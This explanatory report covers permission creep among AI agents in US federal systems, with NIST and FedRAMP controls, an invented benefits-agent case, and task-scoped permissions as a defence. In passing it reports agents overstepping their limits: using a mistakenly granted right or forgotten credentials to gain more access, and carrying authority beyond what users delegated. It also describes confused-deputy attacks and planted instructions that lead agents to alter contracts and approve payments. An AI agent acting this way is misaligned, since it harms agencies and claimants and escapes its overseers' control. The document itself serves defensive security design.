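# Permission creep when AI agents accumulate access across government systems

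## How an AI agent's access builds up

A government keeps its records in many separate systems, each with its own list of who may do what in it. A benefits agency might hold case files in one system, send letters from a second and keep claimants' bank details in a third. Employees who stay for years tend to accumulate rights in more and more of these systems, because agencies add rights when the work requires them and don't remove them when it ends. Security specialists call this permission creep (also privilege creep or access creep) and have dealt with it among human staff for decades. Agencies now give accounts to AI agents too, and an agent's access can grow in the same way. Each grant is sensible by itself, but the agent can end up with more access than any official would have approved at once.

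### Accounts, permissions and agents

An account is the record by which a system recognizes a person or a program. What the account can do depends on its permissions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the federal government's security guidance, prefers the word "privilege", and its glossary entry *privilege* defines it as a right that lets an entity reach something otherwise restricted. Open-Measure's *Privilege (Dictionary Entry)* reproduces a narrower 2003 textbook definition, in which a permission is one operation on one object. By that definition, a bank teller who can both debit and credit customer records holds two permissions. "Access to the case system" is therefore too coarse a description, because reading a case file and writing in it are separate permissions, and only the permission to write lets the holder damage the file.

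An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, through software tools. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists permissions among an agent's basic attributes, alongside its goals and its model. Since the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29, federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI, though Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reports that some departments still use both the old and new terms. A search of federal documents therefore needs both. The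 legal definition has not changed.

An agent's permissions are hard to settle in advance because the agent chooses how to carry out its task. A conventional program that copies wage records every night has fixed needs, whereas those of an agent told to sort out a claimant's query can vary. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent (only the permissions its work requires) when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. A team can grant broad permissions at the start, or it can grant a few and add another each time the agent is refused access. The second approach looks more careful, but it is the one that leads to permission creep.

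ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a guide by identity specialists from government and industry, puts most current US federal deployments at levels where agents handle tasks and people review the major decisions. But reviewers see what an agent did with its access, which may be only a small part of what that access allows.

### An identity of its own, or a borrowed one

An agent can have its own account and permissions, in which case the system's logs show the agent as the actor. It can also use a person's account if that person gives it a password or an access token (a string of characters that stands in for a login), but then the system may be unable to tell the agent from the person.

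Letting an agent borrow a user's login is quick, but it can give the agent all of the user's access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of GitHub, a site where programmers store code. With one older type of token, an agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Similarly, a caseworker who lends an agent her login gives it all the access she has accumulated over fifteen years, including permissions she no longer needs.

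*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Their main concern is accountability, since a shared login makes it hard to tell afterwards who acted. Delegation is a middle arrangement in which the agent keeps its own identity and carries a limited part of a user's rights. Microsoft observes in its July 2026 security guidance that teams consistently fail to say clearly whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix.

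Giving an agent its own account helps establish who did what, but it doesn't keep the agent's access small. An agent using a borrowed login has too much access from the first day, while one with its own account can accumulate too much over months, even if each addition is properly approved.

### Creep, escalation and the confused deputy

Permission creep differs from privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that nobody meant to grant. The CyberWire's glossary entry *privilege escalation attack* describes the exploitation of "a bug, oversight, or misconfiguration". Permission creep requires no such flaw, because someone with the authority to grant each permission did so on purpose. An auditor who checked the approvals one by one would find them in order.

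A single agent's access can grow first through ordinary widening of its job and then through escalation. In *AI Agents*, a post from the security vendor Oasis, Dern (2025) imagines an agent that looks for savings on a company's cloud computing bill. It starts with read access to billing data. The developers like the results and let it shut down idle machines as well, which is an ordinary widening of the job. By mistake, they also give it the right to change access rules, and the agent uses that right to obtain more access. The escalation begins with that mistake. A check for configuration errors might have caught it, but would not flag access that everybody intended.

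Writers on AI agents do not always distinguish permission creep from privilege escalation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "capability creep" for an attack in which an agent gathers access through a chain of tool calls. Each call is authorized, but their combined effect exceeds what anyone intended, a result the survey calls "semantic privilege escalation." The attack can finish in one session, much faster than office workers accumulate permissions. As the survey explains, a control that judges each request separately cannot detect the combined effect, and the same is true of the slower kind of creep.

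The confused deputy is a different and older problem. Norm Hardy, a systems architect, named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. By Hardy's account, the company's compiler (the program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run) was in the same directory as the billing file. The engineers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

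Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. The user gave it authority to write the debugging output, and its license gave it authority to write the statistics. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program with high permissions that somebody leads into using them for a person who lacks them.

Hardy insists that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and that it became wrong when the engineers added the license, which changed what the old feature could do. They had a good reason to add the license, but to see the danger they would have had to review every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

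The same pattern can occur with agents. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent had permission for every action. ATARC uses the term "confused deputy" more broadly, to include an agent with excessive inherited permissions that an attacker takes over. Hardy's narrower sense is more useful here because his compiler was never taken over. It did what its builders had designed it to do, but for the wrong person. Permission creep helps determine how much damage such a mistake can cause.

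### Why permissions pile up

People usually accumulate excess access when they change roles. TechTarget's *privilege creep* describes an employee who moves to new duties, keeps the old permissions for a transition period, and still has them after it ends. Monofor's *Privilege Creep (Access Creep)* also describes project access that nobody revokes, and managers who set up a new hire by copying a colleague's permissions, including the excess ones.

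An agent accumulates access as its work grows, even though it doesn't change departments. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because its first use only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the agent needs write access. Rather than redesign the role, the team grants broader access than it intended. Microsoft also warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice if it has no built-in expiry date. Copying an existing role is at least as tempting for a new agent as for a new hire, since a role that works for one agent will probably work for the next. Standard roles also fit agents badly. Okta's *Privilege creep in NHIs and the principle of least privilege* (NHIs are non-human identities, meaning the accounts of programs) points out that organizations designed these roles for people with stable jobs.

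Several of these accounts come from companies that sell access-management products, and they describe scenarios without measuring how often they occur. The mechanism is still believable, because a missing permission stops the work and somebody complains within the hour, while a surplus permission disrupts nothing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and remarks that excess authority persists because its holders mostly never use it.

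When an employee transfers, resigns or retires, someone has to handle the change and can ask which accounts to close, though TechTarget's example shows that they may not ask. An agent keeps running after the need for its access has passed, with no outward change to prompt a review. Dern notes that agents often have no designated owner and no formal process for removing access that is no longer needed.

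*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found that the works dealing directly with permissions are few and recent. The literature it covers has mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them as circumstances change or letting them expire. Agents that start afresh with each task avoid the problem only because their permissions reset. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 44 incidents in which a grant stayed in force after its original conditions had changed. In 28 of them, those with more autonomous agents, the agent carried earlier access or authority into later activities beyond what the user had delegated. The other 16 mostly involved disclosure of material that the grant no longer covered, or never had, and in these the reach of the old grant had changed without the user granting anything further.

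### An invented example: the benefits agent

In this invented example, an AI agent helps a benefits agency process claims. It has its own identity, and over 18 months it receives seven permissions in six systems run by three agencies.

| Month | Permission | System (agency) | Approver | Reason at the time | Needed at month 18? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read case files | Case system (benefits) | Case system owner | Summarize claims for caseworkers | Yes |
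| 2 | Read wage records | Wage database (tax) | Wage database owner | Check reported earnings | Yes |
| 5 | Write case notes | Case system (benefits) | Case system owner | Record the results of checks | Yes |
| 8 | Send letters | Correspondence system (benefits) | Head of correspondence | Ask claimants for missing documents | Yes |
| 11 | Change payees' bank details | Payee register (benefits) | Payee register owner | Clear a backlog after a bank merger | No: backlog cleared in month 13 |
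| 14 | Read tax summaries | Tax summary service (tax) | Tax data-sharing officer | One-time income comparison | No: finished in month 16 |
| 17 | Release held payments | Payment system (payments) | Head of payment operations | Release payments once checks clear | Yes |

Permission creep is the set of permissions an agent holds but doesn't need. At month 18 the agent holds seven permissions and needs five of them, so its creep is the other two, changing bank details and reading tax summaries. Comparing totals can miss creep, because an agent that holds seven permissions and needs seven may lack one it needs and still have one it doesn't.

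*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of this measure for single workflows. At each step, it counts the permissions that the agent needed for an earlier step, will not need again, and can still use. It counts these separately from permissions that the task never required. If we count in months instead of steps, the benefits agent has had an unneeded power over bank details for five months and unneeded access to tax data for two, a total of seven permission-months. All of its permissions were necessary at some point.

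Yu and colleagues' simulation also compared granting all the permissions a task would need at the start with granting each one on first use. Across 12 small workflows, both policies left exactly the same amount of stale access, an average of 13 permission-steps, and neither ever revoked anything. This result follows from how the test was built, so it is closer to a calculation than to a finding about agents in use. But the benefits agent is an example of the second policy, and it still has two permissions left over even though it received none early.

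An agent can use its permissions in combination, which a count of leftover permissions doesn't show. Seven permissions make 21 pairs (7 × 6 ÷ 2). Only one pair, reading case files and writing case notes, is within a single system. The other 20 span two systems, and 14 of those span two agencies. Each approver saw only their own system. Federal approval generally works this way because each system runs under its own authorization to operate (ATO), a senior official's written acceptance of that system's risk. In month 17, the head of payment operations considered one permission, and granting it created six new pairs.

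Most of the 21 pose little risk, but an agent that can both change bank details and release payments can redirect money. Accountants try to give these powers to different people, a rule known as separation of duties. Here, the owner of the payee register approved the agent's access in month 11, when it had no power over payments. The head of payment operations approved the second permission six months later, without being able to see the payee register, so neither was careless. The agent could redirect money without intending to steal it. It could be a confused deputy, acting on a false request from someone who has neither permission.

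In this case, removing the leftover permissions would also break up the dangerous pair, because the bank-details permission happens to be a leftover. If the backlog work had still been under way at month 18, that permission would not have counted as creep, but the agent could still have redirected money.

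## The view that existing federal access rules suffice if applied to agents

Each official who approved a permission for the benefits agent followed the procedure for one system, but the agent could still redirect money. Some security specialists think agencies can deal with such cases under their existing access rules. An agent is software that reaches federal systems through accounts, and agencies had rules for accounts long before language models used them. Under those rules, someone must approve each account, limit it to what the work requires, and later review it and remove any excess access. An agency that leaves an agent with access to tax data after the job is over has already failed to follow those rules, and it might well neglect a special rule for agents too.

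### Old problems in new software

Identity specialists at NIST are the main proponents of this view. In their August 2026 post, Fisher and Galluzzo write that many of the difficulties with agents are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". People lend their passwords to agents, as they used to do with colleagues. Developers give an agent an API key, a string that lets any program holding it call a service, and leave the key in a configuration file where others can find it. Roles carry more access than the job needs, and the post lists "entitlements creep" among the causes. The remedies, also familiar, are to give each agent its own identity, make its credentials expire quickly and keep its permissions narrow.

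Federal access rules already cover software. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, covers accounts for services as well as people, and its rule on least privilege extends to "processes acting on behalf of users". An agent that summarizes case files for a caseworker fits that description. Much of the technology also exists. According to the NIST post, organizations can already issue tokens that are narrow in scope and work with only one recipient.

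A separate set of rules for agents would require an agency to decide which of its programs counted as agents, and would give developers a reason to argue that theirs did not. The multinational guide led by the Australian Signals Directorate urges organizations to bring agents into their current cybersecurity and risk frameworks rather than treat them as a standalone capability, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026). That advice takes privilege creep into account, since the guide names it as one of the main risks.

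Identity specialists at ATARC say that current access systems assume users log in, work at human speed and have fairly fixed permissions, and that agents break all of these assumptions. This is a good reason to check agents more often than people, but a weaker reason to replace the rules, because they mostly let each agency decide how often to check.

Fisher and Galluzzo accept that agents create new problems, and they expect the standards to evolve. They also concede that even an agent with tight permissions may come across forgotten credentials and use them to get more access. They claim that the solutions will be built on established practice, but their claim concerns identity technology in general, at companies as well as agencies. Whether the federal approval process is good enough is a separate question that depends on how that process works.

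### How a federal system gets its authorization

Circular A-130, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to authorize their information systems. They do so through the Risk Management Framework, which NIST sets out in Special Publication 800-37. Revision 2, published in December 2018, has seven steps:

1. **Prepare.** The agency assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and draws the authorization boundary around the system.
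2. **Categorize.** Staff rate the harm that would follow if the system's information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable. The ratings are low, moderate and high.
3. **Select.** They choose controls from SP 800-53, starting from a standard set (a "baseline") for that rating and adjusting it to the system.
4. **Implement.** They put the controls in place and record how they did it.
5. **Assess.** Assessors test whether the controls work, and the agency lists the weaknesses it still has to fix.
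6. **Authorize.** The authorizing official studies the results and accepts or rejects the risk that remains.
7. **Monitor.** The agency tracks changes, keeps testing the controls and reports to the authorizing official until it retires the system.

The authorizing official is a senior federal official or executive who answers for the risk of running the system. Staff can prepare the file and give advice, but the official cannot delegate the decision. The official approves a system by issuing an authorization to operate (ATO), which may have conditions and an end date. Agencies that monitor their systems well enough can switch to ongoing authorization, which has no fixed end date but requires the official to keep reviewing the risk.

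An authorization to operate (ATO) covers everything inside a system's authorization boundary, which by federal definition excludes connected systems that have their own authorization. When an official authorizes a case-management system that draws on a tax database, the ATO covers the case-management system and its side of the connection, while someone else remains responsible for the tax database.

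An agency may authorize an agent as a system in its own right, with a boundary around the model, its tools and its stored memory, or add it as a component to a system that already has an ATO. Alternatively, the owner of an existing system may create an account for the agent, as for a new employee, which normally requires an account manager's approval but no new ATO. This last route is the quickest, and an agent that gets accounts on six systems this way can gain wide access without any authorizing official considering the agent itself.

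After a system is first authorized, a scheduled date or an event can trigger a new authorization decision. In SP 800-37, NIST's examples of such events include a new operating system or application, a change in how the system processes personal information, a new mission for the organization and the arrival of a new authorizing official. A change to the system counts as significant if it is likely to have a substantive effect on security or privacy. Connecting an agent for the first time may well meet that test, but adding one permission to an existing account probably does not, because agencies treat such requests as everyday administration. An agent's access can therefore grow a great deal through such additions without triggering a new decision.

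### The controls that bear on permission creep

If the authorization decision misses small additions, the controls inside each system have to catch them. SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements (numbered additions to a control), of which six matter most here.

| Control | What the agency must do | What it could reveal about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Approve accounts and their permissions, monitor their use, review them at set intervals and disable those it no longer needs | An account with no current purpose or responsible manager |
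| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that different people must hold, and set permissions to match | Two permissions that are dangerous together |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks require | A grant that was too wide from the start |
| AC-6(7), review of user privileges | Check at set intervals whether holders still need their permissions, and remove or reassign them if not | A leftover permission |
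| CA-3, information exchange | Approve exchanges of information with other systems, document them and review the agreements | A new link between systems |
| CA-7, continuous monitoring | Decide what to measure and how often, analyze the results and report them to officials | Changes since the authorization |

AC-6(7) is the closest control in the catalogue to a rule against permission creep. NIST explains that the need for a permission can change over time, and expects the organization to act if a reviewer cannot confirm that the original reason still holds. A permission therefore needs a continuing justification, even if it has caused no trouble. This control is the best argument for the view, because a properly conducted quarterly review of the payee register would have removed the benefits agent's power over bank details before the agent gained the power to release payments.

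However, the controls let an agency choose how often to review permissions and which roles to cover, so it could comply on paper by reviewing an agent's permissions once a year. The baseline for low-impact systems also omits AC-5 and AC-6, so an agent might hold accounts on several such systems, none of which had to apply least privilege.

Some of the rules' wording fits people better than programs. AC-2 requires agencies to tell account managers when a user leaves or transfers, or when an individual's need to know changes. To apply this rule to an agent, an agency has to name equivalent events, such as the end of a project, a change of model or the departure of the employee who runs the agent. AC-5 concerns the duties of individuals, and an agency that reasonably extends it to agents has to decide whether two agents built on the same model count as separate parties. One misleading document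 might fool both agents and so defeat a separation of duties that two employees would have to conspire to get around.

An agency can comply with CA-7 and still miss permission creep, because the control lets it choose what to measure. If it tracks the share of account reviews that staff finish on time, the figure can be perfect while an agent's access keeps growing. Recording how many permissions each agent holds and how many it has used in the past month would make the growth obvious.

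### NIST's identity project and the unfinished overlays

NIST has begun work on applying the existing rules to agents. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The planned result is a voluntary practice guide showing organizations how to do this work.

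The project's narrow scope would cover agents inside an organization, where staff can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. It would exclude systems that only generate text from a model's training, as well as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The suggested uses are office work, security operations and software development. This is a sensible place for a federal agency to start, although "inside an organization" does not describe an agent that works across three agencies.

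Most of the standards that Booth and colleagues list deal with how an agent proves what it is and what it may do. OAuth tokens give a program limited access to a service, and OpenID Connect adds information about who is asking. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, relies on both. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it.

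Two other standards on the list have more to do with permission creep. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) automates the creation, updating and removal of accounts across systems, so an agency could use it to close all of an agent's accounts when a project ends. Next Generation Access Control represents users, data and policies in a single graph. If the payee register and the payment system were both in one graph, software could look for an account that has dangerous powers in each. The two agencies would first have to agree to put their policies in the same graph.

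The paper also names NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, which NIST (2026) finalized on September 15. Better protection makes it harder for a thief to use an agent's access, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can access.

Booth and colleagues leave open how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated after it gains new tools and sources, and whether the user is entitled to see the combined answer. Suppose a caseworker may see a claimant's address and an agent may also read wage records and tax summaries. The agent's answer could reveal the claimant's employer, working pattern and household finances, although no single source contained all of that. Federal guidance on categorizing information already warns that harmless items can become sensitive when combined. But staff apply that guidance in the second step of the framework, when they rate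 a system whose contents they know, whereas an agent makes new combinations while it works. NIST's own specialists still treat the question as open, so they do not think the existing rules answer everything.

NIST received over 600 formal responses to the paper, and the demonstration project was still being planned, according to the program entry for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference session on November 10. The August post drew on those responses and announced a sequel on principles for designing agent identity. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), written with three NIST colleagues, followed on October 27.

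*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a paper from outside NIST, describes two difficulties for the approach. First, an agent can alternate between working on its own and acting for a user, so it may properly use its own permissions at one moment and the user's at the next. Second, some agents operate a computer through its screen, as a person would, which bypasses the authorization controls on programs' direct connections. In that case the system still enforces the permissions of whichever account is logged in, so the rules for accounts continue to apply, but the narrow tokens that NIST recommends have no effect.

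A second NIST project would adapt SP 800-53 itself for AI through overlays, which are selections of controls from the catalogue adjusted for one kind of system. On August 14, 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper for a series of AI overlays, with single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses. In January 2026 it published an annotated outline for a different use, predictive AI. On October 20, 2026, the project's page, renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent uses as proposed and offered only the predictive AI outline for download.

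An overlay could settle many of the uncertainties in the controls. It might set a review interval for agents, define what counts as a transfer, or extend separation of duties to software. More than a year after the concept paper, each agency still has to decide these points for itself. Supporters of this view can fairly answer that the underlying controls already apply, since an overlay only adjusts them.

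### Cloud services, defense systems and White House rules

Many agents will reach agencies as commercial cloud services, which go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP checks a cloud service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. It is replacing its older process, Rev5, with a faster one called 20x. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI company Perplexity was the first to pass the full 20x process at Class C, which is closest to the old "moderate" level.

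FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced new Consolidated Rules, which become mandatory on January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, but will keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028. So for some time, two agents doing similar work may have passed different kinds of checks.

The 20x access requirements are close to what NIST's specialists recommend and more demanding than a yearly review. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) calls for authorization that is least-privileged and just-in-time, meaning that an account receives access when it needs it. Providers must review this authorization persistently for "all user and non-user accounts and services", which plainly covers agents. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) adds that providers should use automation to manage the lifecycle and privileges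 of every account, and links this to AC-6(7) among other controls.

The Consolidated Rules also change what happens when a provider alters its service. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider first decides whether a change is significant. If the change would move the service to a different certification class, it needs a new assessment. Otherwise the provider classifies it as routine recurring, transformative or adaptive and follows the rules for that category. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says providers used to give 30 days' notice of every significant change and now do so only for transformative ones. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) says the process still requires strict change management.

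These rules cover the provider's service, but permission creep will often happen on the customer's side. If an agency connects a certified agent to another of its own databases, the provider may have no change to report. The agency remains responsible, and FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the rules, describes the agency's own review of the federal system whose boundary includes the cloud service. A certificate does not approve everything the agent can reach, and FedRAMP now says that it "certifies" a service, which makes it clearer that authorizing its use is a separate act.

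The Defense Department has gone further in changing the process. In September 2025 it announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. The department said its earlier practice relied too much on static checklists and manual work, and it wanted to replace them with automation and continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring should help with permission creep because it can detect a new permission on the day someone grants it. The construct also promotes reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts another's security assessment. Reciprocity saves repeated work, but it could also let an agent into another system based on an assessment that didn't cover the agent's combined access.

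OMB's Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, uses a statutory definition of AI that includes an "intelligent software agent". It required agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, such as testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. A use counts as high-impact mainly because of what the AI's output decides or does, such as serving as a principal basis for a decision on somebody's benefits. An agent that only drafts letters could fall outside that category and still hold permissions in a dozen systems. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that OMB's government-wide AI guidance did not fully address the major privacy risks (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

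OMB has also replaced its 2021 requirements for security logs with a new memorandum, M-26-14, which the White House presented as a way to cut red tape (CyberScoop, 2026). Logs matter for this view because a reviewer who applies AC-6(7) to an agent needs to know which permissions the agent has used. If an agency keeps too few logs, the reviewer has to rely on what the team that runs the agent says.

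### One authorization, many systems

The main objection to this view is that each ATO covers one system, while an agent can work in many. A reader who commented on the NIST post similarly wrote that "every individual authorization can be valid" and it may still be impossible to tell whether the agent is acting within the intent and authority it started with.

Most of the relevant controls do not answer this objection. Agencies usually carry out AC-2 and AC-6(7) system by system, so a reviewer of the payee register sees the agent's permissions there but not in the payment system. CA-3 is more relevant because it concerns links between systems, but if an agent logs in to two systems as an ordinary user and carries information from one to the other, there may be no connection between them to document. If the agency treats the agent as a system, CA-3 applies to each of its links, and an optional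 enhancement has the agency trace exchanges further downstream. Even then, the agreements describe flows of information and do not compare the agent's permissions across systems.

AC-5 is the control that agencies could use to detect conflicting permissions across systems. NIST notes in its discussion of the control that conflicts between duties can span systems and applications, and it expects organizations to consider all of their systems when they write their policy. An agency that did this would look for pairs of permissions like the benefits agent's, even when they spanned two systems. The objection is therefore overstated if it means that the federal rules overlook combinations of permissions.

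Deciding who would make the comparison is harder, since the owners of individual systems usually cannot. Within a single agency, the chief information security officer could do it, or the "risk executive", SP 800-37's term for a person or group that considers risk across the whole organization. An authorizing official for the agent itself would be even better placed. If the agency authorized the agent as a separate system, one file could list all of its permissions on other systems, and each new permission would be a change to a system for which this official is already responsible. The agency could decide in advance that any new power to write data or move money counts as a significant change. SP 800-37 allows all of this, but an agency can also comply by giving the agent one ordinary account after another.

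Between agencies, no official has this role by default. The benefits agency's risk executive has no authority over another agency's payment system. SP 800-37 allows officials from different organizations to authorize a system jointly and share responsibility for its risk. Three agencies could do that for an agent they all give access to, but they would also have to agree on later changes. Requesting one more account is much easier, so a team with a deadline is unlikely to propose a joint authorization unless required to.

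Fisher and Galluzzo's NIST post offers ideas that could support a reply. If agencies recorded each agent's identifier in a registry, an official could find that agent's accounts wherever they were. The post also mentions two technical tools. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people, agents and services, so that the authority shrinks as each passes it on. AuthZEN is a standard method for systems to refer access decisions to an outside decision point.

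Transaction Tokens would help when one agent asks another to act for it. They would not have stopped the benefits agent, because two owners gave it its two powers directly, so there was no chain of delegation in which its authority could be narrowed. A shared decision point might have stopped the agent, but only if the decision point had a rule against holding both powers and could recognize the agent in both systems.

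An agent may be hard to recognize across systems. In August 2026, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Without one, the payee register and the payment system may list the same agent under different names. An official who wanted to apply AC-5 across both would first have to work out that the two accounts belong to the same agent.

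Supporters of this view can attribute this to a failure to apply the rules rather than a flaw in them. That is a good answer for an agent that stays within one agency, because AC-5 and AC-6(7) already give the agency what it needs to find and break up a dangerous combination of permissions. It is much less convincing for an agent that works across agencies, because no official has the duty to compare the agent's permissions across them. Assigning that duty would create a new rule, even if the text of SP 800-53 did not change.

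## The view that permissions should be granted for one task and then expire

Under the existing rules, a permission stays in place until a reviewer finds and removes it. Some researchers think an agent should instead receive permissions for one task and lose them when the task ends, so that removal doesn't depend on a reviewer. Under this approach, the benefits agent would have lost its power over bank details in month 13, when the backlog cleared, four months before it gained the power to release payments.

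### Why organizations settled for roles

The idea is much older than AI agents. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder included least privilege among eight design principles for protecting stored information. They defined it as using "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They explained that a program with few privileges does less damage when it fails, and that auditors have fewer programs to check if somebody misuses a privilege.

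The word "job" there means a piece of work, but most organizations have applied the principle to jobs in the sense of positions. They give every caseworker the same permissions, enough for anything a caseworker might have to do. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes this as a compromise, made because changing a person's access for every task takes too much staff time and coordination. A caseworker who handled 30 claims a day would need 30 requests, 30 approvals and 30 removals. Changing permissions this often would also violate another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly as a matter of routine.

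Noyan argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text that a program can read. Software can then work out the permissions in milliseconds, so staff have no queue of requests to process.

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare agents with phone apps. An app usually has one purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it, and an analyst can check that list against the code. The permissions an agent needs depend on its task, so they can't be listed until it has one. If a programmer asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, the agent needs no GitLab access beyond opening that issue and writing in its comment box.

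### From a task to a set of permissions

Suppose a caseworker asks the benefits agent to check whether a claimant's reported earnings match the wage records and note the result. Software outside the agent turns the request into a list of permissions: read this claimant's case file, read their wage records, and add one case note. This software should use only the request and other trusted input, because documents the agent opens later may contain planted instructions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that uses trusted input to set an upper limit on access for the whole task.

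Written rules, a trained classifier or a language model can translate a task's instructions into permissions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) recommends converting plain-language instructions into structured permissions that a machine can enforce and a person can audit. *CAPMAS* (2026) tested automatic translation by matching requests with descriptions of 3,176 tools. The best model found exactly the right set of permissions for about 91% of requests, in 17 milliseconds, and never selected more than ten tools.

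Next, an issuing service creates credentials for the permissions on the list. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls for credentials that last as short a time as possible and work only for the program that received them, so that a thief cannot use them. Many organizations already issue temporary credentials through just-in-time access tools. But according to Noyan, those tools grant access to a session or an identity, and do not use the content of the task to work out which permissions it needs.

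Each time the agent tries to use a tool, a checkpoint compares the request with the list. Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation, the principle that a system checks every access to every object. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the user's authority may have changed since then. The checkpoint also has to be separate from the agent's model. *Delegation Without Trust* points out that if the model decides on access, an attacker who hijacks it can grant themselves access.

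The credentials stop working when the agent has written its note or the time limit passes, whichever comes first, and the next claim starts with a new list.

Authorities in several countries, including Singapore and China, advise limiting agents to the access their tasks require, but this advice is not legally enforceable. A common recommendation in 2026 is to tie permissions to the current task instead of the agent's lasting identity, and to require new authorization for anything outside that task.

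### How narrow a permission can be

A permission can be limited at several levels. The table applies them to the earnings check.

| Level | Example of a limit | What the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The agent may use the case system but not the payee register | Any action in the case system |
| Call | It may read case files but not delete them | Reading any claimant's file |
| Argument (a detail within the call, such as a claim number) | It may read only this claimant's file | Seeing everything in that file |
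| Data returned | It receives the earnings figures but not the medical notes | Passing the figures on |
| Delegation | A helper agent receives only the wage lookup | Repeating the lookup until the permission expires |

In a November survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe working designs at each of these levels. Progent, for instance, checks both each tool call and its arguments, while AirGapAgent limits the private data that reaches a conversation. The levels work best together, because a limit on tools alone would let the benefits agent read every claimant's file to check one.

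An agent can hand part of its task to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes that planning for every handover in advance is impractical because agents can discover other agents while they work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent trained to give its helpers narrower access. In one case, the main agent had to judge a disputed boundary change and assigned the satellite images, the survey measurements and the legal definition to three different helpers. The trained version gave each helper fewer tools and a smaller part of the workspace than the untrained version did, and still completed the task.

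The permissions that a task needs also depend on how the agent decides to do it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a report that an agent could prepare either by processing approved records locally or by retrieving a larger dataset and sending it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every one of its permissions, even though the task can be done without them. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to compare plans before it asks for access, and to look first for an adequate plan that needs only the permissions it already has.

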